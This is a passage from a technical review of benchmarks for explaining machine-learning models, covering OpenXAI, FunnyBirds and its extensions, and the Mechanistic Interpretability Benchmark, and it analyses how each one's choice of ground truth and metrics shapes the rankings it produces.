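- Signed rank agreement requires both, and no feature qualifies, so it is 0.
- Pairwise rank agreement uses all the features and counts the pairs that both lists put in the same order. The explanation reverses B and C, and B and D, so it is 8/10.

OpenXAI also reports Spearman's rank correlation between the two complete rankings, which is 0.7 here.

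Two other metrics need no ground truth. PGI (prediction gap on important features) adds a little random noise to the top features and measures how much the predicted probability changes, so higher values are better. PGU does the same with the remaining features, so lower values are better. Three stability metrics measure how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly.

### Why three methods score 1.000

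The March 2024 revision reports the following feature agreement for the logistic regression on HELOC. Vanilla Gradients is OpenXAI's name for the plain gradient.

| Method | Feature agreement |
|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradients | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.910 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.205 |
| SHAP | 0.195 |
| Random | 0.149 |

These results follow almost entirely from the choice of ground truth. A logistic regression with coefficients w computes the probability

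p = σ(w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

and its gradient is

∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) × wᵢ

The factor p(1 − p) is positive and the same for every feature, so the gradient ranks the features as the coefficients do. SmoothGrad averages many such gradients and gives the same ranking. These methods could have scored below 1.000 only if the software contained an error.

Integrated Gradients matches the coefficients only because Agarwal and colleagues switched off its usual multiplication by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the distance from the baseline. Each score is then a multiple of wᵢ, but the scores no longer satisfy completeness.

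The coefficients of LIME's linear model estimate the same multiple of wᵢ, with some sampling error. Gradient × Input returns a multiple of wᵢxᵢ instead. For a linear function of independent features, SHAP gives wᵢ(xᵢ − average of xᵢ), which also depends on the feature's value. This shared dependence probably explains why Gradient × Input and SHAP have nearly the same score.

The coefficients measure how much the weighted sum changes when each feature changes, while the products measure how much each feature contributes to the sum. Suppose a lender's model has a coefficient of 2 for missed payments and 1 for existing debt, with both features measured relative to the average applicant. One applicant is at 0.1 on missed payments and 3 on debt. The gradient ranks missed payments first, because a small increase in them would change her result more than an equal increase in debt. Gradient × Input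 ranks debt first, because debt contributes 3 to her weighted sum and missed payments contribute only 0.2. Debt is therefore the better explanation of why the lender refused her.

The coefficients w are also the same for every applicant, so a method that ignored the applicant and always returned w would score 1.000, even though OpenXAI is meant to test explanations of individual predictions.

Feature agreement is symmetric, because two lists share the same features whichever one is the ground truth. If Agarwal and colleagues had chosen wᵢxᵢ as the ground truth, the same explanations of the same model would have ranked in almost the opposite order. Gradient × Input would have scored 1.000, and Vanilla Gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad would each have scored 0.205.

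PGI and PGU do not provide independent support for the published ranking. PGI adds noise of the same size to each numerical feature, and in a logistic regression the effect of that noise is proportional to the feature's coefficient. PGI therefore measures the same thing as the coefficients and favors the same methods.

XAI-Bench, an earlier tabular benchmark from Liu and colleagues (2021), generates data from known distributions so that researchers can compute exact Shapley values. Agarwal and colleagues object that models trained on such synthetic data may not follow the rule that generated the labels. This objection would not apply to Shapley values computed for the trained model, but using those values as ground truth would favor SHAP, much as OpenXAI's ground truth favors gradient-based methods.

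### What changed between 2022 and 2024

The abstract of the first version, from June 2022, described 22 metrics and the "first ever public XAI leaderboards". The 2024 abstract lists 11 metrics and omits that phrase. The lower number probably reflects a different way of counting. The original 22 were eight faithfulness metrics, three stability metrics and 11 fairness metrics, which compared the other 11 between groups such as men and women.

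The results changed too. On HELOC, feature agreement in the first version was 0.957 for the three gradient methods, 0.932 for LIME, 0.586 for SHAP, 0.582 for Gradient × Input and 0.498 for random scores. Much of the difference seems to come from the values of K over which agreement is averaged. The top K of a random ranking of 23 features should contain, on average, K/23 of the true top K. The mean of K/23 is about 0.52 for K from 1 to 23, close to the first version's 0.498 for random scores. For K from 1 to 6, about a quarter of the features, the mean is 0.15, which matches the 0.149 reported in 2024.

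Scores in the first version also could not reach 1, because it measured the area under a curve of agreement against K that started at K = 1 rather than 0. A perfect method could score only 22/23 (0.957) on HELOC and 6/7 (0.857) on COMPAS. Starting at K = 1 also lowers the expected random score on HELOC from 0.52 to 0.50.

Neither change explains what happened to sign agreement and PGI. These are the COMPAS results for the logistic regression:

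| Method | Sign agreement, 2022 | Sign agreement, 2024 | PGI, 2022 | PGI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradients | 0.790 | 1.000 | 0.109 | 0.058 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.790 | 1.000 | 0.109 | 0.058 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.299 | 1.000 | 0.148 | 0.058 |
| LIME | 0.836 | 0.999 | 0.108 | 0.058 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.507 | 0.311 | 0.129 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.527 | 0.310 | 0.128 | 0.033 |
| Random | 0.245 | 0.107 | 0.116 | 0.029 |

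In 2022, Agarwal and colleagues reported that LIME was best on sign agreement while gradient methods did relatively badly. The derivation above shows that a gradient has the same signs as the coefficients, so the methods themselves cannot have caused this result. The software may have explained whichever class the model predicted for each person. The gradient for one class is the gradient for the other with every sign reversed, so the signs would all be right for some people and all wrong for the rest. This is consistent with Vanilla Gradients reaching 49% of the maximum on HELOC, where the classes are balanced, and 92% on COMPAS, where they are not.

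SmoothGrad's score of 0.299 had a standard error of zero, so it was the same for every defendant. This would happen if the software had returned magnitudes without their signs.

The other main finding of 2022 was that SmoothGrad's explanations were the most faithful by PGI and PGU. But SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients ranked the features identically by magnitude, so their PGI should have differed only by chance. The difference probably arose because the software selected features by their signed scores, which would put large negative scores last, and only SmoothGrad's scores were unsigned. SmoothGrad no longer has this advantage in the 2024 results.

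The stability results reversed as well. In 2022, the values closest to zero counted as best, and in 2024 the lowest values did. SmoothGrad's score for relative input stability on HELOC went from −3.724, the lowest of all the methods, to 10.00, the highest of the six explanation methods. A researcher who applied the 2024 rule to the 2022 scores would have wrongly chosen SmoothGrad for its stability.

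### The leaderboard in 2026

In January 2026, the OpenXAI leaderboard still showed the 2022 results for the original six datasets and six explanation methods. It had no outside submissions, and some cells still read "TBD". *OpenXAI* had promised in its conference abstract to add text and image datasets in regular updates, but the leaderboard still covered only tabular data. SourcePulse's *OpenXAI by AI4LIFE-GROUP*, a summary page from March 2026, lists the code as last changed about a year earlier.

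Some leaderboard entries contradict the paper they come from. On German Credit, the leaderboard gives Gradient × Input a feature agreement of 0.785 for the logistic regression. The 2022 paper gives 0.126, which is below the random baseline of 0.167. The method's whole German Credit row on the leaderboard is a copy of its SynthGauss row, and the error already appears in a picture of the leaderboard in the 2022 paper.

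The PGI and PGU columns for logistic regression on HELOC appear to be swapped. The paper gives LIME a PGI of 0.104 and a PGU of 0.156, the worst of all methods on both. The leaderboard has the two numbers the other way round, so LIME looks best. The swap may have misled Agarwal and colleagues, since they write in the 2022 text that the HELOC leaderboard shows LIME to be considerably more faithful than the other methods.

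If a researcher scored a new method by the 2024 procedure and got 0.97 on HELOC, it would rank above the gradient methods at 0.957, even though 0.957 was a perfect score under the old procedure. The leaderboard has no version number to alert readers to the difference. OpenXAI's *quick start* also calls the scoring software differently from the 2024 paper.

### A tabular benchmark with the other ground truth

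Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, made the choice that Agarwal and colleagues did not. His benchmark has three synthetic tasks with 20 features and three classes. In the linear task, only the first five features matter. Each class c has a score, the sum of W_cj × xⱼ over those features, and the label is the class with the highest score after some random noise. The ground truth for feature j is proportional to

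|W_cj × (xⱼ − average of xⱼ)|

so it depends on the individual input as well as the weights. The other two tasks use nonlinear rules, such as sin(x₀) + x₁² or x₀x₁ + x₂. There, Katakam computes the gradient of the true rule and multiplies it by the input.

He trained a neural network on each task and scored explanations only for correct predictions. His own method, AGOP-IxG, is a variant of input × gradient. It first averages the products of gradient components over the training data to find the directions in which the model's output often changes. It then gives more weight to the part of each gradient that lies in those directions and removes the rest.

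The table shows Spearman's correlation with the ground truth (higher is better) and the share of attribution on irrelevant features (lower is better), averaged over four runs.

| Method | Linear: correlation | Linear: irrelevant share | Sparse nonlinear: correlation | Sparse nonlinear: irrelevant share | Interaction: correlation | Interaction: irrelevant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.066 | 0.516 | 0.244 | 0.534 | 0.402 |
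| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.160 | 0.511 | 0.409 | 0.466 | 0.496 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.245 | 0.403 | 0.453 | 0.432 | 0.526 |
| Input × gradient | 0.521 | 0.299 | 0.400 | 0.461 | 0.431 | 0.536 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.172 | 0.358 | 0.619 | 0.230 | 0.629 |

The correlations understate how well the methods match the ground truth. The 15 irrelevant features in the linear task all tie at zero in the ground truth, so a method that gives them slightly different scores cannot exceed a correlation of about 0.76, even if everything else is right. Katakam reports no random baseline, but attribution spread evenly over all the features would have an irrelevant share of 0.75 on the first two tasks and 0.70 on the third.

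LIME does well on the linear task but does worst on the other two, where a linear approximation fits badly. OpenXAI's agreement scores could not have revealed this weakness because they cover only logistic regressions.

However, Katakam takes the ground truth from the rule behind the labels, so Faber and colleagues' objection applies again. If the network's class scores had been the same as the rule's, input × gradient would have matched the linear task's ground truth almost exactly. The correlation between them was only 0.521, so the network must compute its scores differently, even though it was 92.1% accurate.

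One reason is that only the differences between class scores affect the label. If a feature had a weight of 1.5 for all three classes, it would change their scores equally and never affect which class scored highest. It would still count as important in the ground truth, though a network could leave it out without losing accuracy. Katakam's network probably learned only the differences. AGOP-IxG found two main directions in the network's gradients for the linear task, which is how many the differences between three classes span. The three sets of weights would normally span three.

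The networks also reached 100% accuracy on the noisy training labels of the nonlinear tasks, compared with about 85% on test data. They had to memorise the examples whose labels contradict the rule, and may have used irrelevant features to do it, so some of the attribution to those features could be faithful to the network. AGOP-IxG removes parts of the gradient that are unusual in the training data, which could bring an explanation closer to the rule but further from the network. Its lead shows that it recovers the rule best, which is useful for studying the data, but not that it describes the network best.

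The products in the interaction task raise the same issue as the choice between wᵢ and wᵢxᵢ in OpenXAI. For the score x₀x₁ + x₂, with x₀x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1.5, Katakam's ground truth assigns 2 to each of x₀ and x₁, and 1.5 to x₂. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline would split the product equally, assigning 1 to each of x₀ and x₁, so x₂ would rank first. This mattered little in practice, since Integrated Gradients and input × gradient have almost the same results.

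Katakam also tested the methods on two real datasets, Adult Income and Credit Card Default, using ROAR (remove and retrain). For the features that a method ranks highest, ROAR replaces every value with the feature's average, then trains a new model and measures the loss of accuracy. Retraining avoids testing a model on inputs unlike its training data, but it measures a feature's value to the new model rather than its role in the original.

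The five methods performed almost identically. On Adult Income, their average accuracy as ROAR removed up to half of the features ranged from 78.8% to 80.1%, compared with 81.5% at the start. AGOP-IxG came last. Removing the top 5 to 10% of features slightly raised accuracy for four methods, probably because other columns contained the same information. Katakam concludes that all five methods find comparably important features. Without a random ranking for comparison, the results could also mean that too many columns overlap for ROAR to distinguish good rankings from poor ones.

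## FunnyBirds and its 2026 extension: measuring importance by removing parts

OpenXAI takes its ground truth from the coefficients of a logistic regression, but a neural network has no coefficients that can be read this way. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) measure the ground truth on the network itself. They render pictures of cartoon birds, remove one body part at a time and record how much the network's output changes.

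### Birds built from parts

Every bird has the same neutral body, to which a program adds a beak, eyes, feet, wings and a tail. Hesse and colleagues designed 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 6 kinds of wings and 9 tails. The classes are 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations, drawn at random. The program also adds random objects to the background and varies the lighting and viewpoint. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, and a human expert classified 97.4% of the test images correctly.

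Because the birds are 3D models, the program can render the same scene without the tail, and the new picture shows whatever the tail was hiding. Let f(x) be the network's raw score for a class, before the network converts its scores into probabilities, and let Sⱼ be part j. The importance of that part is then

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without Sⱼ)

If the score is 12 for the complete bird, 7 without the tail and 11 without the beak, the tail has an importance of 5 and the beak an importance of 1.

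A network that had never seen a bird without a tail might react to how unusual the image looks rather than to the missing evidence. Hesse and colleagues therefore removed between zero and five parts from each image in half of the training set. According to *What You See Is What You Certify* (2026), which reuses the dataset to study unseen combinations of parts, 41% of the training images lack at least one part. An incomplete bird can fit several classes, so the training target splits the probability equally among all classes that have the remaining parts.

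The measured importance describes the network as trained. If the network does not use beaks, removing the beak does not change its output, so gⱼ is zero even though the beak is part of the class definition. This avoids the problem that Faber and colleagues raised about ground truth taken from the data. Unlike planted clues, this method does not require proof that the network uses the intended evidence, and it also works for wrong predictions.

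### From pixel scores to part scores

To compare an attribution with gⱼ, Hesse and colleagues add up the pixel scores inside each part, after widening its outline slightly to include the edges. They then compute three main scores, each between 0 and 1:

- Correctness is the average rank correlation ρ between the explanation's part scores and gⱼ, rescaled to (1 + ρ) / 2.
- Contrastivity uses two other classes, each of which shares a different pair of parts with the bird. The explanation for one class should give that class's pair more importance than the explanation for the other class does.
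- Completeness combines four tests of the parts whose share of the attribution exceeds a threshold. Keeping only these parts should preserve the prediction, and removing them should change it. They should also include enough parts to identify the class, and leave out parts that hardly affect the network's score.

Only the correctness test compares the explanation with the full set of measured importances. One of the completeness tests still takes its ground truth from the dataset. For example, a bird's tail and wings might be enough to identify its class, and so might its tail, beak and feet. An explanation passes if it covers either set, even if the network uses the other.

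The rescaling makes correctness look higher than it is, because a random ranking scores 0.5 on average. A correctness of 0.59 means a rank correlation of only 0.18.

### Results on three networks

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. The table shows some of the results for two convolutional networks (VGG16 and ResNet-50) and a transformer (ViT-B/16). RISE is a black-box method that hides random regions of the image and gives a pixel a high score if the class score tends to be high when that pixel is visible. Chefer LRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers.

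| Method | Correctness: VGG16 | Correctness: ResNet-50 | Correctness: ViT-B/16 | Contrastivity: VGG16 | Contrastivity: ResNet-50 | Contrastivity: ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Input × gradient | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
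| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Chefer LRP | – | – | 0.74 | – | – | 0.95 |

The methods are better at finding the parts that belong to a class than at ranking parts by importance. On ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients almost always passes the contrastivity test but ranks the five parts only slightly better than chance. The order of the methods also depends on the network. RISE has the highest correctness on the transformer but is close to chance on ResNet-50.

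Taking absolute values lowers the contrastivity of Integrated Gradients on all three networks. Hesse and colleagues suggest that negative scores help identify the parts that do not belong to a class.

BagNet, a network designed to be explainable, had the best average of the three scores, 0.90. It classifies small patches of the image separately and adds up the results. Removing one part from the image has little effect on how the network processes the others, so a single score per part describes the network well.

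LIME's average of about 0.30 is misleading. Hesse and colleagues treated LIME's output as a map that marks each pixel as important or unimportant. Since such a map does not rank the parts, they entered 0 for correctness and contrastivity, although LIME's regression coefficients could have supplied a ranking. A correctness of 0 would otherwise mean a perfectly reversed ranking, and even random importance scores would get about 0.5.

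Hesse and colleagues published the images and the evaluation code, and later papers report their own results. *SIC* (2025), for example, lists a correctness of 0.72 for its explainable network beside the 2023 scores of three others. *ConEx* (2026) still uses the same three scores and their average.

### When either part is enough

Suppose a network outputs 1 if an image contains part A or part B, and a given image contains both. Removing either part alone doesn't change the output, because the other is still there, so both get an importance of zero even though the output depends only on them. Shapley values also include the effect of adding each part to an image without the other, so they give each part one half.

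| Network's rule | Removal: A | Removal: B | Shapley: A | Shapley: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if A or B is present | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| 1 if both are present | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| ½ for each part present | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Removal scores distinguish the three rules, unlike Shapley values. But the removal scores for A and B add up to 0 under the first rule and 2 under the second, although removing both together changes the output by 1 in each case. The removal score is the one needed to find out whether the network would still recognise a bird with a hidden tail, but two zeros would mislead someone who wants to know what the prediction depends on.

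Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that gⱼ assumes a simplified network that processes each part separately. They argue that any explanation has to simplify, and that an attribution already gives each feature only one score. Their completeness tests remove several parts together, which partly makes up for the assumption that parts are processed separately.

Redundant parts are common in FunnyBirds. For any class, 21 other combinations differ from it in exactly one part. The 50 classes were drawn at random from 2,592 combinations, so the chance that none of those 21 is also a class is about 67%. So for roughly two thirds of the classes, a bird that loses any one part still fits only one class. A network that had learned its training targets perfectly would give that class a probability of 1 before and after the removal. If f were this probability, all five parts would have an importance of zero.

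The raw score can still change when the probability stays at 1, so the parts can usually be ranked. However, some changes in the raw score don't affect the prediction. If removing the tail lowered the scores of all 50 classes by 3, the tail would have an importance of 3, even though every probability would stay the same.

Training on incomplete birds probably makes the problem worse. It rewards the network for recognising a class even when any given part is missing, which encourages the "A or B" behaviour that removal scores describe badly. But without this training, removing parts would not be a fair test.

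### Methods that compute the ground truth

An explanation method could also remove the five parts one at a time and report the changes, which would take only five extra runs of the network. *DECAF* (You, 2026) tested this. It first repeated the RISE experiment with the published networks and got within 0.005 of the original correctness scores. It then ranked the parts by the size of the change after each removal.

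| Method | Rank correlation: ResNet-50 | Rank correlation: VGG16 | Rank correlation: ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing each part | 0.757 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| RISE, 6,000 masks | 0.115 | 0.452 | 0.576 |

On the FunnyBirds scale, the scores in the first row are 0.88, 1.00 and 0.99, higher than any correctness score in the 2023 results. They are this high because the method and the ground truth are nearly the same calculation. The ResNet-50 score probably falls short of 1 because You's study ignored the sign of each change, and removing a part can sometimes raise the model's score.

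The 2026 extension also built a ground truth from two other ways to remove a part: filling its area in from the surrounding pixels, or covering it with background texture. With this ground truth, the average correlation for single removals was only 0.324. The extension's own method, DECAF, which compares the network's outputs for the two images while gradually revealing both, reached 0.406. The networks had presumably never seen such fillings, so some of the changes in output may be reactions to unfamiliar pictures. Even so, the measured importance of a part such as the tail depends on what replaces it.

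The definition also puts Shapley values at a disadvantage. In a test on photographs with outlined parts, where the ground truth again came from removing parts, the correlation was 0.477 for single removals and 0.433 for exact Shapley values. The lower correlation doesn't make Shapley values less faithful, since they measure something different.

### Silhouettes, time series and tables

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, September 2026) extended the removal approach to three other kinds of data. The last column gives the models' F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

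| Data | Input | How a part is removed | Model | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary images | silhouettes of the birds | turn its pixels into background | ResNet-50 | 0.89 |
| Time series | distance of each point on the outline from the bird's centre, up to 1,251 steps | remove it from the picture and trace the outline again | linear classifier on automatically generated features | 0.63 |
| Tabular data | three features between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.01 | lower the feature by one step | small neural network | 0.98 |

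The silhouettes have 47 classes instead of 50 because some birds differed only in colour. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that the low F1 score on time series does not invalidate the test, since the ground truth describes what the model does, even when the model is wrong.

The removals are less clean than in the original. An eye in front of the head is invisible in a silhouette, and turning its pixels into background would cut a hole in the head that a bird rendered without eyes would not have. Removing a part can also shorten the outline. If the tail takes up 200 steps of the time series and the body behind it only 40, every later point moves 160 steps earlier. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues keep the centre fixed so that each step refers to the same place on the bird, but this fixes only the point from which they measure distances. Part of the change in output may therefore come from the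 shift rather than from the missing part.

They tested nine methods, though not all on every kind of data. T-SHAP computes Shapley values for segments of a time series, and they count its two variants separately. LORE fits simple rules to the model's outputs near the input. SIM, their main metric, scales the explanation and the ground truth so that each adds up to 1, then measures their overlap:

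SIM = Σ min(eⱼ, gⱼ)

where eⱼ is the explanation's score for part j. AUC measures whether important places score higher than randomly chosen ones, with 0.5 for a random explanation.

| Method | Silhouettes: SIM | Silhouettes: AUC | Time series: SIM | Time series: AUC | Tabular: SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 0.522 | 0.709 | – |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.442 | 0.646 | 0.560 |
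| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.007 | 0.500 | 0.601 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | – | – | 0.980 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | – | – | 0.636 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | – | – | 0.642 |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | – | – | 0.386 | 0.490 | – |
| T-SHAP, windows | – | – | 0.424 | 0.490 | – |
| LORE | – | – | – | – | 0.784 |

A third metric, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the explanation's distribution is from the ground truth, so lower is better. LIME has the lowest value on silhouettes (1.217), RISE on time series (0.790) and Gradient on tabular data (0.092).

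On silhouettes, LIME ranks last by SIM but first by the other two metrics. LIME and Kernel SHAP both start by grouping similar pixels into regions, which on a silhouette separates the bird from the background. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the high AUC to this grouping and conclude from SIM that neither method assigns the right importance to the individual parts.

The SIM scores on silhouettes also vary widely around their averages. Integrated Gradients has a standard deviation of 0.430, close to the maximum of 0.485 for scores between 0 and 1 with this average, so most images must score close to 0 or 1. Kernel SHAP's published standard deviation of 1.210 is impossible on this scale. It matches the value for the same method's Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it is probably a copying error.

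RISE scores highest on time series, at 0.522, but it is hard to say how good that is without a score for an explanation that gives every time step equal importance. Kernel SHAP scores 0.007, which means its explanations barely overlap with the ground truth. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that it fails because it treats every time step as a separate feature, and that their small set of reference series may also have lowered its score.

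### Why the gradient wins on the table

In the tabular test, "removing" a feature means lowering it by 0.01. A change this small shifts the output by almost exactly 0.01 times the gradient, so the ground truth is close to a gradient and the gradient method scores 0.980. OpenXAI's ground truth similarly favored gradients.

The label in this test is 1 if

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

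For an input of (0.9, 0.2, 0.2), the sum is 0.610, so the label is 1.

| Feature | Value | Contribution to the sum | Fall in the sum after one step down |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 | 0.494 | 0.0013 |
| x₂ | 0.2 | 0.077 | 0.0037 |
| x₃ | 0.2 | 0.039 | 0.0019 |

The first feature supplies four fifths of the sum, and setting it to zero would change the label. Yet it ranks last in the ground truth, because the sine curve is nearly flat at 0.9. If the network has learned the rule, an explanation that reported the contributions would have a SIM of 0.38, while one that gave each feature a third of the importance would have 0.79. The low scores of Integrated Gradients and Kernel SHAP, which both compare the input with zero, are therefore weak evidence against them.

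The network's F1 score of 0.98 is also weak evidence of how well it handles new inputs. Three features with 101 possible values each allow about 1.03 million different rows, but the dataset has about 4 million, so nearly every test row probably also appears in the training data.

### From cartoon birds to photographs

Hesse and colleagues compare FunnyBirds to a laboratory experiment, which gives up realism to gain control. They tried photographic backgrounds and textured parts, but the networks learned to ignore these and the results hardly changed. They recommend using FunnyBirds alongside benchmarks with natural images. *FunnyNodules* (2025) is closer to an application. It uses synthetic medical images and also measures correctness and contrastivity on them.

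Nobody can re-render a photograph without the bird's tail, and cutting the tail out leaves a hole that still shows its shape. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, therefore divide each photograph into 16 equal patches and black out one at a time. They first fine-tune the network on images, half of which have one random patch blacked out. An explanation method's score is the rank correlation, without rescaling, between each patch's total attribution and the fall in the network's score when that patch is blacked out.

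The best method that works with any network reached only 0.25 on ResNet-50, while BagNet reached 0.797. The best settings for the cartoon birds were not the best for photographs. Integrated Gradients, for example, worked best with a black baseline on FunnyBirds but with a different one on photographs.

The extra training changes the network being explained. Hesse and colleagues found that the probability of the correct class differed by 0.049 on average between the original and the retrained ResNet-50, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG16. When they skipped the extra training and tested the original network on images with patches blacked out, the ranking of explanation methods correlated at 0.89 with the ranking on the retrained network.

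## The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark: a leaderboard with hidden test data

FunnyBirds measures the importance of a bird's tail by removing it from the picture and recording how the network's output changes. Researchers can test a part of the network in the same way, by changing what it computes and recording the effect on the output. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained model works internally, relies heavily on such experiments. In April 2025, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), which compares methods for language models on two public leaderboards, using hidden test data.

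### Circuits and causal variables

Suppose a language model completes "17 + 25 =" with 42. An attribution like those in the earlier benchmarks would score the input tokens, whereas a circuit consists of the parts of the model that do the addition. Mueller and colleagues treat the model as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. An edge joins two nodes if one takes the other's output as input. A circuit is a set of nodes and edges that can perform the task without the rest of the model.

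A causal variable is a quantity that the model may compute while working out its answer. For example, a model adding 17 and 25 may carry a one from the units to the tens, as a person would. To test whether a place in the model holds the carry, Mueller and colleagues run the model on 30 + 47, which has no carry, and copy the activations (the numbers the model computes) from that place into the run on 17 + 25. If the place holds only the carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

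Methods that find circuits closely resemble attribution methods. Activation patching replaces the value on one edge with its value for another input, records the change in the output, and repeats this for every edge. That takes too long on large models, so edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the change from a gradient:

score of the edge from u to v = (aᵤ − a′ᵤ) × ∂m/∂aᵥ

Here aᵤ and a′ᵤ are the outputs of u for the two inputs, aᵥ is the input to v, and m measures how strongly the model's output favors the right answer. The formula applies input × gradient inside the model, with the second input as the baseline. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the two inputs, as Integrated Gradients does.

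### Tasks, counterfactual inputs and test sets

The circuit leaderboard covers 11 combinations of tasks and models:

| Task | Example | Instances | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" (Mary) | 40,000 | GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B |
| Arithmetic | the sum of 13 and 25 | about 75,000 | Llama |
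| Multiple choice | the colour of a box, which the prompt states | 260 | Qwen, Gemma, Llama |
| ARC, easy | school science questions | 5,000 | Gemma, Llama |
| ARC, challenge | harder science questions | 2,500 | Llama |

The leaderboard for causal variables adds RAVEL, a set of questions about the country, continent and language of cities.

Every prompt has fixed counterfactual partners. For "The sum of 27 and 64 is:", one partner has 42 and 29 as the numbers to add. To remove a part of the model, the benchmark replaces its value with the one it has on the partner prompt. This avoids the problem of blacked-out patches and deleted words, because each part receives only values that the model really produces.

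However, the partner prompt limits what a circuit can show. One IOI prompt says that Nick and John spent time at a car dealership and that Nick then offered a nail to someone. Its partner changes only the second "Nick" to "Bob". These models read from left to right, so their activations before that word are the same for both prompts, and replacing one prompt's with the other's has no effect. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the counterfactual input largely defines the task.

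Researchers can develop methods on public training, validation and test data, but only the organisers have the private test set. For IOI, the private prompts use names and objects that do not occur in the public training or test data. The baselines did about equally well on the public and private test sets. For example, the public and private CMD scores (defined below) of EAP-IG-inputs, a version of EAP-IG that takes its steps between the two input texts, differ by at most 0.01 in every column.

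### Faithfulness at ten circuit sizes

To score a circuit C, the benchmark leaves C intact and gives every other part of the model its counterfactual value. Let m be the model's score (logit) for the right answer minus its score for the counterfactual one. With N for the full model and ∅ for the empty circuit, in which every part has its counterfactual value,

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

In the arithmetic example, the full model might score 91 four points above 71, and the empty circuit might score 91 four points below 71. A circuit that scores 91 two points above 71 then has a faithfulness of (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. If it scored 91 eight points above 71, its faithfulness would be 1.5. Faithfulness can exceed 1 when the circuit leaves out parts of the model that reduce the right answer's lead.

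Faithfulness usually rises as a circuit grows, so a comparison at one size could depend on which size the researchers chose. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure f at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and define two scores:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

Cₖ is the circuit that contains a share k of the edges. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CPR favors parts that help the model reach the right answer. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. CMD favors circuits that behave like the full model, including its weaknesses.

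CPR and CMD are computed on different circuits, even for the same method. For CPR, Mueller and colleagues select the edges with the highest scores, and for CMD those with the largest absolute scores. This explains how EAP-IG-inputs can have a CPR of 3.70 and a CMD of 0.04 on IOI with Gemma. If both were computed on the same circuits, the CMD would be at least 2.70.

Half of the range from 0 to 1 lies between 50% and 100% of the edges. The trapezoidal rule, which Mueller and colleagues use to approximate the areas, gives each size a weight of half the distance between its neighbours:

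| Share of edges in the circuit | Weight in CPR and CMD |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 2% (five sizes) | 3.4% |
| 5% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 20.0% |
| 50% | 40.0% |
| 100% | 25.0% |

The published scores of random circuits fit these weights. A random circuit recovers almost nothing until it includes the whole model, where f is 1 by definition. Its CPR should therefore be 0.25 and its CMD 0.75, which are the published values for GPT-2.

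A person could hope to understand only small circuits, but these hardly affect either score. Suppose one method recovers 90% of the behaviour at every circuit size from 0.1% to 50% of the edges, while another recovers nothing up to 5% and everything from 10% onwards. The first has a CPR of 0.924 and a CMD of 0.075, and the second has 0.925 and 0.074. The second method scores slightly better on both, although it needs a hundred times as many edges to recover most of the behaviour. With circuit size on a logarithmic scale, the area under the curve would be about 0.91 for the first method and 0.38 for the second.

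Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism in *Slaying the Hydra*. They show two faithfulness curves for Qwen3-1.7B on subject-verb agreement. CPR and CMD both rank the curve that rises late and then overshoots 1 above the one that rises early. The paper's own circuit recognition score, which uses a logarithmic scale, reverses that ranking.

### One model with a known circuit

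Nobody knows which edges a correct circuit for Llama should contain, so CPR and CMD measure only how circuits behave. To create one setting where the correct circuit is known, Mueller and colleagues followed InterpBench, an earlier collection of models trained to implement known circuits. They trained a small six-layer transformer to solve IOI through a simplified version of a circuit previously found in GPT-2.

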